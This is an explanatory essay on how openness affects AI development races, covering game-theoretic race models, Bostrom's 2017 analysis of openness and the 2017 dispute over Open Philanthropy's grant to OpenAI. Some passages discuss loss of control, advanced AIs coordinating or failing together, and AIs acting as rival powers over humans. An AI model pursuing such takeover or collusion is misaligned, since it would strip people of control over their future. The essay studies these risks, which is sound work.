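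Suppose two teams in the model have an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1. A leader with a capability of 0.6 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.4, so the risk is 60% whatever its rival's capability. Suppose a tester then publishes both teams' capabilities. If the rival is at 0.55, the risk rises to 90%. If the rival is at 0.1, the leader can choose full safety and the risk falls to zero. No technology has changed hands in either case. But if the leader now gives the weak rival enough code to raise its capability from 0.1 to 0.55, the risk rises from zero to 90%.

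A company that publishes only its test scores reveals its capability but keeps its technology. If it publishes the weights, it reveals its capability and gives the technology away, because anyone can test and use the model. A private licence or a theft transfers technology without revealing anything to the other competitors.

### Luck, and rivals that catch up

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its two-state version, a lead in performance only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 77% chance when it is 6. As decisiveness rises without limit, luck disappears and the *d*/*e* rule returns.

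They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise the chance of winning. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, luck makes close rivals much less willing to cut corners, while weak states that cannot see their rivals keep taking risks. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, though few real competitors know nothing about their own abilities.

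Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its real position. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite instead sped up the American programme by showing the Americans that the contest was close. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test them. The missile case also fits the model poorly, because the Air Force thought it knew that the gap was large, and in the public-information version a large known gap is a reason to stop racing.

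*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a race can become safer when the state that is behind catches up, whereas the 2013 formula implies that a closer race is always more dangerous. In the 2022 model, states learn over time and decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up, so helping it adds risk. But a very hostile state that is not far behind may deploy early because it sees no other way to win, and then the shared risk falls if it catches up. The 2013 model has no such case because its weaker team never wins.

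Stafford and colleagues also found that making a risky technology safer can lead states to deploy it sooner, which cancels part of the benefit and sometimes all of it. This matters for sharing safety methods, which many people regard as the least controversial kind of openness. The economist Li Gan found a milder version of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three competing laboratories. When Gan raised the share of computing power that each laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories also moved more computing power into capability research, at the expense of their customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on research, the same safety effort would have reduced it to 4%.

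A leader could also attach conditions to what it shares. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. But when being ahead is very valuable, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is moderate.

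### More competitors

Open code and weights can let new teams into a race, so it also matters how the number of teams affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled a fixed pool of resources divided among AI companies. They found that dividing it among more companies moved resources from safety to speed. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. With enough firms in their model, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

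Gan's model gives similar results, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. However, in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the others less reckless. The private-information case of 2013 had a similar exception. More teams probably increase the danger when each can see the others close behind, but the result depends on details that nobody has measured for real AI companies.

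### Publishing everything at once

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

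Gan then removes the common rule and supposes that every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. None can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's AI, so it takes account of all the danger it adds. In the ordinary race it takes account of only a third, because its own system is one of three. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace the common rule would have set.

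Removing the lead eliminates all safety in the 2013 model but produces the slowest and safest race in Gan's. Teams in the 2013 model can still cut corners separately after sharing, and whoever does so keeps the advantage. Gan's laboratories share every advantage as soon as they have it, so they gain nothing by cutting corners.

In practice, openness looks more like the 2013 case. Gan writes that actual releases fall short of his ideal because they come with a delay, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. A company that releases last year's model while developing the next one in secret helps its rivals catch up without reducing what they would gain by winning.

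The numbers also depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 75% from the scenario rather than estimating it. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. In the main case, the slower pace means spending only 0.06% of computing power on capability research, which is hard to imagine from companies that make their money by selling better models.

### Seeing a rival slow down

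In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a team therefore can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too. Whether teams would follow a rival in this way became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies voiced support for slowing development.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms push their technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Suppose going further has become so dangerous that neither would do it alone. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, either can safely stop first, because it knows its rival will then want to stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens.

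The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, both race to disaster, even if neither is that kind. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call transparency "double-edged".

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. They can also hide new models for some time before releasing them. If safety research moves at half a firm's top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices. When the danger is low, the firms race anyway, and when it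 is high enough, they can hold back however long models stay hidden. In between, they can sustain mutual restraint only if the hidden period is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track models inside the companies. The evaluators would need to report how capable the models are, but would not need to give rivals the technology.

In the 2013 model, information was harmful because it showed teams when cutting corners would benefit them. Here, teams can also use it to make their own restraint depend on their rival's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a related reason for hope. It models two countries choosing between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race at a fixed, lower level of safety, and finds that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium.

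### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that safety slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, one reader objected that an AI would need to be safe in at least some respects to be useful. Where that is true, the careful team loses less time than the formula *c* − *s* implies. The models also simplify the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that the two players are identical and that neither can affect how fast safety progresses.

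The 2013 model has no government regulator, and the same LessWrong reader proposed adding one. In the two-team example, a regulator that could enforce a minimum safety of 0.8 would keep the risk at or below 20%, however small the lead became. It would have to measure safety and enforce the minimum on every team, including foreign ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider other government policies, such as encouraging mergers or entering the race with a cautious public project.

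The 2013 model also includes only total disaster or no disaster. It leaves out smaller accidents that teams could learn from or that might frighten governments into acting. If such accidents come first, openness about them could make every team more careful, a benefit the formulas omit.

Finally, the race in the 2013 model ends when the winner's AI works. The model understates the risk of sharing because it leaves out misuse by people outside the race who picked up the code or weights that the teams published. It also understates the risk of secrecy, because its formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if the winner's AI works perfectly, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

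## 2017: Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, who helped build the 2013 race model, later tried to weigh the effects of openness that its formulas leave out, including what the winner does with its power. He circulated *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a working paper in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in February 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work that dealt with the question directly. The people he thanked for comments included all three founders of DeepMind, which had a new competitor in OpenAI.

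Bostrom's argument is almost entirely qualitative. He lists the effects of openness and says whether each counts for or against it, but he assigns no probabilities and calls his conclusions tentative. Unless he says otherwise, "openness" means releasing all relevant source code as promptly as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. No large laboratory went that far in 2016, though Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their work at conferences and released some of their code. Bostrom points out that a laboratory could be far more open, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings. He asks whether somewhat more openness than usual would do good or harm.

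### The near term

For the near term, Bostrom asked whether openness would speed up AI progress and whether faster progress would be good. Releasing existing code clearly helps more people use it, but he expected the effect to be small because so much was already public.

In the long run, openness also affects how much companies are willing to spend on research. A tradition in economics going back to Joseph Schumpeter holds that a firm invests less in new ideas if it cannot keep them to itself and profit from them. But companies have other reasons to do research they give away. Doing research keeps their staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries. The inventor also gets a head start, because copying takes time. A mining company that finds a better way to extract ore can still profit from using it on its own deposits, even if every competitor copies it. Researchers like to publish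 because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can hire better people. Ilya Sutskever privately gave this reason for OpenAI's early openness.

Bostrom therefore distinguishes a rule that makes everyone more open from one laboratory's decision to be more open. A rule might reduce research spending across the industry, and he could not say whether it would speed or slow progress. A single laboratory's decision leaves most of its competitors' incentives unchanged, so it probably speeds progress, especially in theoretical work. This is not certain either, and he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovations sometimes displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

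Bostrom thought faster AI progress would be good on balance in the near term. For example, self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of the about 1.2 million deaths caused by road accidents each year. He also saw dangers in autonomous weapons, state surveillance, cyberattacks and the failure of complex automated systems, but could imagine benefits in the same areas, such as surveillance that prevents terrorism. He would keep the code for autonomous weapons closed. Few other such exceptions are possible, because basic AI research produces general methods that people can apply to almost anything.

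Bostrom concluded that, in the near term, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". He based this largely on extrapolating from earlier technologies, which mostly made people better off after a hard transition. He did not extend this conclusion to AI at or above human level. There, he examined how openness could affect the control problem and the political problem by speeding up development, making the race closer, or letting more outsiders take part.

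### Faster progress

If openness brings superintelligence sooner, some people who would otherwise have died before it arrived will live to benefit from it. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so even a modest change in the date could matter a great deal to people now alive. An earlier superintelligence might also reduce the risk of catastrophes from other sources, such as nuclear war or synthetic biology.

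Greater openness also leaves less time to prepare. Safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so greater openness overall helps them less than it helps people making AI more capable. If capability research speeds up by a fifth and safety research does not, a safety method that would have been ready just in time arrives too late. Bostrom also thought safety research was probably growing faster than capability research in 2016. If so, a delay would let safety become a larger share of all AI work before the critical period.

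Bostrom gave all of this little weight because he did not expect slightly more openness to change very much when advanced AI arrives. He thought the closeness of the race was much more important.

### Losing the option to go slowly

When every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom argues that a leader with such close rivals loses the option of pausing. His example is an AI that works but needs another six months of work on how to control it. This work may have had to wait because the right method of control could depend on details of the finished system. A developer with a year's lead could finish the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by a rival that might be less careful.

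Bostrom expected that in a large enough group of competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait. This is close to Scott Alexander's argument about the most careless person in the world, but it applies even without a hard takeoff, as long as the remaining safety work takes longer than the leader's head start.

The leader also loses the option of running an AI that is safe but less effective. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its makers might have to limit its abilities. Competitors without such limits would then overtake the leader even if nobody had paused. A developer far enough ahead could accept the handicap until researchers made safe AI just as fast. If that proved impossible, the developer could use its lead to bring about worldwide coordination that kept the more dangerous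 systems from running.

A lead gives a developer time for caution, but Bostrom offers no general reason to expect the developer to use that time for safety rather than profit or power. His argument shows that closing the gap removes a valuable option, but how valuable it is depends on who holds the lead.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from April 2017, cited Bostrom's paper and applied its reasoning to OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible close competitor, and that sharing its results made it easier for others to compete, including some who might care less about safety.

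Racing can also reduce openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Bostrom's paper but adds that racing is likely to make developers secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A race could therefore be very close even when there is little openness. In 2025 the leading companies were competing hard while withholding more about their models than they had a few years earlier.

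### Less chance of capture, less chance of coordination

A closer race has a political advantage, because a single developer is less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's hope that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower". He agrees that openness makes it more likely that many people's preferences will shape the future. How much this is worth depends on one's values and on whose preferences would otherwise prevail.

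But openness also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton need not be a tyranny, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton that could settle the world's most serious disputes.

His main reason for wanting one is that attack may turn out to be easier than defence. Biotechnology might, for example, make it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. With many independent powers, somebody would eventually release it, whether by accident, in a war, during blackmail or out of a wish to end the world. Bostrom thought the same could be true of cyberwarfare, nanotechnology, drones or something that only a superintelligent AI would invent. He later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis. The additional defenders that Sam Altman expected from having more actors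 would be little help against a weapon they could not afford to stop.

Bostrom also worried about the AIs themselves. If copying a digital worker costs only electricity and hardware, owners will keep making copies until the last one earns just enough to cover its costs. If these workers can suffer, that competition would make it hard for owners to treat them well. Software moves easily across borders, so a country that passed laws to protect them would lose the work to countries that did not, and only global coordination could prevent this.

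Bostrom judged that, for someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk, the political effects of a closer race are negative overall. This judgement is one of the most disputable steps in the paper. He called a lower chance of capture "attractive" and said a lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic", but did not estimate either. A large lead could let a well-meaning developer organise global cooperation, but it could equally let another developer impose its rule. A reader who thinks the second outcome more likely could accept the rest of his analysis and still prefer a closer race.

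### Whether ideas or hardware are scarce

Openness may also change which kind of organisation gains an advantage. If everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more. It can be bought, governments can control it to some extent, and Bostrom described it as fairly widely distributed, including between countries. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computers. When hardware is the bottleneck, openness therefore favours those who are already rich and powerful. Bostrom saw this partly as an argument for openness, since some people would rather have AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than by whichever laboratory happens to succeed.

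The opposite holds if there is plenty of hardware and only ideas are missing. In a completely closed world, every group has to make the necessary discoveries itself, which is very hard for a small group. In an open world, everyone starts from the same published ideas, and the winner is whoever adds the last one.

Bostrom put this into a formula in a note. Suppose that building AGI takes *k* key ideas, and that a researcher finds each at an average rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds any particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ and all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. A group of *n* researchers who share everything finds ideas at *n* times the rate, so it finds any particular idea with probability *q* = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ and all of them with probability *q*ᵏ. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and this ratio grows rapidly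 as *k* rises.

He left the formula without numbers. If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has 20 members, *p* is 9.5% and *q* is 86.5%, which gives these results:

| Ideas each must find | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of 20 succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 86.5% | 9 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 75% | 83 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 65% | 750 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 48% | 62,000 times |

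If AGI needs five ideas and everyone keeps their discoveries secret, the group succeeds about half the time and the lone researcher about once in 128,000 attempts. If someone then publishes the first four ideas, both need only the fifth. The lone researcher's chance rises about 12,000-fold, to 9.5%, while the group's less than doubles. The group is still about nine times as likely to succeed, but the lone researcher now has a realistic chance.

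If twenty people worked separately on that last idea, the chance that at least one of them would find it is 86.5%, the same as for the group. Being in one organisation gives them no advantage when only one idea is missing. If all five ideas were secret, the chance that any of the twenty would find them all alone would be only about 0.016%.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It assumes that all researchers are equally good and all ideas equally hard to find, and it leaves out the cost of computers. He did not know in 2017 whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck, so he considered the overall effect on established powers ambiguous.

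Hardware has since become extremely important, which favours the established powers, as Bostrom said it would. But he pictured hardware as spread fairly widely across the world, and five American companies now own most AI compute. No single company owns most of it, but these five are a much narrower group than the governments, elites and ordinary people he had in mind.

### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

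OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs of similar strength would contain any that went wrong. Bostrom considered this a poor argument for openness, even apart from his worries about a world with many competing powers. Having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act in humans' interests. Competition among members of *Homo sapiens* did little to help other human-like species survive.

The AIs may also share a flaw in their controls, because laboratories that can download each other's code have less reason to write their own. Openness may therefore increase the number of developers but make their AIs more alike, and Bostrom could not say whether it would increase diversity overall.

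Even individually sound AIs could interact badly. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as simple trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. Advanced AIs that can plan, and perhaps coordinate in ways people cannot, might fail together in new ways. A balance of power between them might also end suddenly if one AI or a coalition made a technological breakthrough.

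If a balance did help, Bostrom suggested that a single developer might be better at creating it. That developer could deliberately build several equally capable AIs, whereas independent developers would each build the strongest they could. But the single developer's AIs would probably be more alike.

Bostrom then tried to make a case for OpenAI's plan. It assumes that AIs with different goals keep each other in check, even if they share a design. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, while a single developer would have little reason to build an AI that worked for somebody else. The AIs might then compete to offer people good deals, as companies compete for customers. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. If no state were strong enough to regulate the AIs, Bostrom thought a better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs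 as the powerful states and humans as the small principalities that hoped to survive by joining the winning side.

These objections weaken the plan without disproving it. They show that equal numbers and equal strength are not enough. People would also need AIs that they can control and that differ enough not to fail together, and someone to enforce rules between them. Open publication provides none of these, and it may make the AIs more alike.

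### Letting outsiders in

Bostrom suggests that safety might gain more than capability from outside help. Secrecy keeps out people who could make an AI safer as well as people who could make it more powerful, so at first sight the effects cancel out. But developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since a system that can't do its job soon shows it, while a hidden danger may give no sign. An outsider's view is most useful where insiders are likely to be too optimistic. Bostrom compares the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, where the flu researchers doing the work and epidemiologists from a neighbouring field disagreed about whether it was wise.

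His other reason is that everyone benefits from safety, whether or not they paid for it. Outside researchers and their funders are probably less interested in a particular company's profits, so a larger share of their effort may go into safety. He admits that they might prefer capability work because it could be more fun or better show off their skills. An exceptionally altruistic laboratory might also lose its focus by admitting less conscientious people. But he warns that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so they could easily use this as an excuse for secrecy.

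Outsiders can also prepare better if they know what AI can do and what developers expect next. A government could see when to take over a leading project, which makes nationalisation more likely. Publishing the code would make nationalisation less likely, because the technology would be spread across many organisations and countries, leaving less for one government to seize. Bostrom thought better foresight was probably good on balance, though this depends partly on who would control AI if the state did not. People need to know a project's plans and abilities to have this foresight, but not how its code works.

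### A separate verdict for each kind of openness

Since the effects differ so much, Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately:

| What developers share | His verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good now, probably harmful near the end of the race | Speeds up useful applications, but brings competitors level |
| Data | Similar to code | Some datasets raise privacy problems, and many matter for only one application |
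| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Clearly good | Helps everyone control AI, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may worsen the race |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Favours projects with widely attractive goals and builds trust |

Krakovna, who called the working paper "thorough", published her own analysis a few months later, dividing openness into technical and strategic kinds. Like Bostrom, she wanted developers to reveal more about their aims than about how their systems work, but she also favoured publishing part of an AGI's code.

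Two of Bostrom's favourable conclusions about openness now look less secure. Stafford and colleagues later found that states may deploy a technology sooner once it is safer, which weakens the case for sharing safety methods. And openness about goals builds trust only if outsiders can verify the stated goals. OpenAI's public promises in 2015, for example, went further than its founders' private plans.

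Bostrom does not list trained weights separately. Publishing them affects the race much as publishing code does, but it also gives people a finished system, including people who could never have afforded to train one. His argument about cheap weapons in a world of many independent actors therefore applies to open weights more directly than his argument about closer competition does.

### People alive now and future generations

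Whether openness about code is desirable depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. What Bostrom calls a "person-affecting" view gives special importance to people alive now, while an impersonal view counts all generations equally. On the impersonal view, reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe matters far more than getting the benefits of AI a few years earlier.

His figure for annual deaths allows a rough estimate of how far apart these views are. Suppose superintelligence would end almost all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Someone who cares only about people now alive should then accept nearly one percentage point of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner, because almost 1% of them would die during the wait. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a one-year delay would lose only a millionth of that future,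 so someone who counts all generations equally should accept no more than about 0.0001 percentage points of extra risk.

In a note, Bostrom added that a person-affecting view also makes a closer race more attractive. A civilisation with superintelligence could be so wealthy that even a small fraction of its wealth would give a person almost everything they could want. Getting some share would then matter much more than getting a large one, and close competition makes it more likely that the benefits are spread widely.

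Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view nine years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compared developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Using models, he found that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

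*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal view, which Bostrom had planned to cover but set aside for future work, according to a preamble to the online version. The paper therefore does not withdraw his 2017 argument about existential risk. Its results also support openness less than the 2017 note might suggest. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A developer can do that only if nobody is close behind, so even someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to avoid a close race at the end.

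### A promise that the developer can withdraw

If AGI is still far off, the ideas a laboratory publishes today will have spread anyway by the time the race reaches its last stage. Bostrom therefore considered starting open and closing later, which would bring the early benefits of openness without its later drawbacks. Sutskever had privately proposed the same approach to his colleagues at OpenAI in January 2016.

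Many people favoured openness because they wanted to stop anyone from monopolising advanced AI. A laboratory's early openness does not protect against this if the laboratory can close when its work becomes decisive. It also does little to stop competitors from rushing. They would have less reason to rush if they were sure of sharing the benefits even after losing the race, but they cannot be sure while the leader is free to stop sharing.

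Bostrom thought that early openness could become hard to reverse, through a culture of sharing or through public commitments that a developer could not easily escape. Competitors could then trust that the openness would last, but the developer would have to go on publishing during the final stage, when closer competition does the most harm. He also noted that it may be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one. If so, a laboratory that starts open has less freedom to change its policy later.

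Developers could avoid the dilemma by making a binding promise that covers the benefits of AI but not the technology. In 2017 Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in one another, set up joint ventures, or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good. A neutral third party could monitor their progress and help them coordinate at critical moments.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) turned the idea of shared ownership into a full proposal. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. A foreign rival that owned part of the leading company would gain if that company won. In terms of the 2013 race model, shared ownership reduces enmity without reducing the leader's lead, because shareholders receive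 profits and votes but not the code.

Bostrom argued that shareholders' property rights would be a more reliable basis for sharing than a new international institution, because courts and companies already know how to uphold them. To reassure foreign investors further, the host government could promise not to seize the company, and the company could place some of its data centres abroad. He also considered having a group of countries each send regular coded messages to the data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived.

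Shares would spread the benefits very unevenly. Bostrom estimated that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so open investment is slightly less unequal by this measure. But people in poor countries would still have very little say unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

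Bostrom gave arguments for both a single AGI company and several, without choosing between them. He repeated his earlier point that a leader may need to pause and cannot do so with others close behind, but he also gave the ordinary case for competition, that it tends to bring faster progress and better value for customers. He acknowledged that, at present, the profits and votes his model offers would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their claims, and courts might have little power over a company or government that already has AGI.

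## 2017 to 2018: The argument inside AI safety non-profits

In March 2017, a month after Bostrom's analysis appeared, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) gave a large sum to OpenAI, whose founding plan Bostrom had criticised. The Project was a charitable funder that shared his concern about existential risk. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). The grant started an argument among people who all wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe but disagreed about whether OpenAI made one more likely.

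### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. It received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw the organisation's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from OpenAI's use of the money.

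Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

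Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI's launch announcement about openness. It thought distributing AI broadly might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure against misuse and accidents. Its sources included Scott Alexander's essay attacking OpenAI's original plan. But OpenAI had moved away from that plan before it received the grant. By 2017, its website said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

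The sum was unusually large for the field. Later that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on the control problem long before OpenAI existed, received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The blogger Ben Hoffman calculated that the OpenAI grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he suggested that OpenAI's real gain was approval, because a respected funder now treated it as a safety organisation. His argument depends on the money mattering little to OpenAI. The grant was small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but it was nearly as much as the $38 million that Elon Musk actually gave.

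Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Sarah Constantin, commenting on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman's main essay on the subject, wrote that this looked like nepotism from outside. She also argued that, even without personal ties, paying for influence is harder for the public to judge than paying for good work, which a funder can show them. The funder exercises its influence in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it achieved anything.

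### Hoffman's dilemma

Hoffman published his essay in April 2017. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

If it did, then OpenAI brought competitors closer together by existing and by publishing. Hoffman described how two teams with good intentions could still race. Each has more reason to trust itself than its rival. One team worries that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to be first. The other team notices the hurry, fears that its rival is about to destroy the world, and releases its own AI, which it believes is probably safe.

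In the 2013 race model, teams cut safety only because they mind losing. Hoffman's teams might be happy for a careful rival to win, but they race because neither believes the other is careful. A promise to share the profits would not stop them, but letting each inspect the other's safety work might.

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research would not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, he complained, OpenAI was taking money, attention and talented people away from groups such as MIRI that were working on the long-term problem. Newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would find a field whose most visible organisation mostly made AI more capable.

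He thought it was very good to share research that was nowhere near superintelligence, because it made the world richer, but he objected to describing this as a way of making superintelligence safe. OpenAI's later models were far more capable than anything he was considering, so the first half of his dilemma, in which the research is close to superintelligence, now matters more than the half he believed.

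### The replies

Several commenters thought Hoffman had misjudged the field. One pointed out that Facebook's AI laboratory, Google Brain and probably Microsoft and Baidu were also serious competitors, and that all of them predated OpenAI. Under the 2013 model, if OpenAI was the sixth team to enter, it reduced the average lead by roughly 14%. If DeepMind had been alone before, OpenAI gave it its first rival, which is a much bigger change. Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind, though he noted that Open Philanthropy had singled out the same two organisations.

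Another commenter wrote that other organisations had released far more code than OpenAI, and that DeepMind had also published much of its work. On this view, OpenAI was unusual mainly in its name. The commenter added that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had said OpenAI would not release anything dangerous. Someone else claimed that everyone close to OpenAI knew it was open "in name only". Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and argued that experts should object when an organisation promises the public something they think harmful, whatever insiders say about the real plan. The founders' emails have since shown that the insiders were right about the plan and that Hoffman had reason to object to the promise.

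Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but thought that OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with AlphaGo's. AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for playing Go, a board game that has been part of Chinese, Korean and Japanese culture for centuries. In 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and it then won all 60 of its games against other professionals. Schreiber expected Asian governments to respond with money and supercomputers, and another commenter said that South Korea had already cited AlphaGo when it announced an investment in AI. A laboratory like DeepMind can therefore start a race without sharing its code, by showing publicly what it has built, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik.

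Schreiber's remedy was to speed up safety research as much as possible. He wrote that if somebody could publish a reliable set of safety tests for AGI, it might not matter who built it first. Such tests would help a careful developer who lacked good ones, but a developer who didn't care about safety could decline to run them.

Jeffrey Ladish argued that people who worry about safety gain credibility by making real progress in machine learning, and that MIRI could not earn this kind of respect from AI researchers. When Hoffman reposted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, one reader offered some evidence of this problem, reporting that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who feared superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, said colleagues there took the idea seriously, at least in lunchtime conversation.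 Hoffman replied that respect was useful only if it led to more safety research, and doubted that it would. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, conceded that it was not then investing much in alignment.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano, speaking for himself, agreed in the comments that one more group makes coordination harder, other things being equal. But he thought it nearly as plausible that a group sincerely trying to make AI go well could make coordination easier. He asked Hoffman whether, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, he would leave everything to them because adding a competitor is generally bad. If not, the disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed to good outcomes than its rivals.

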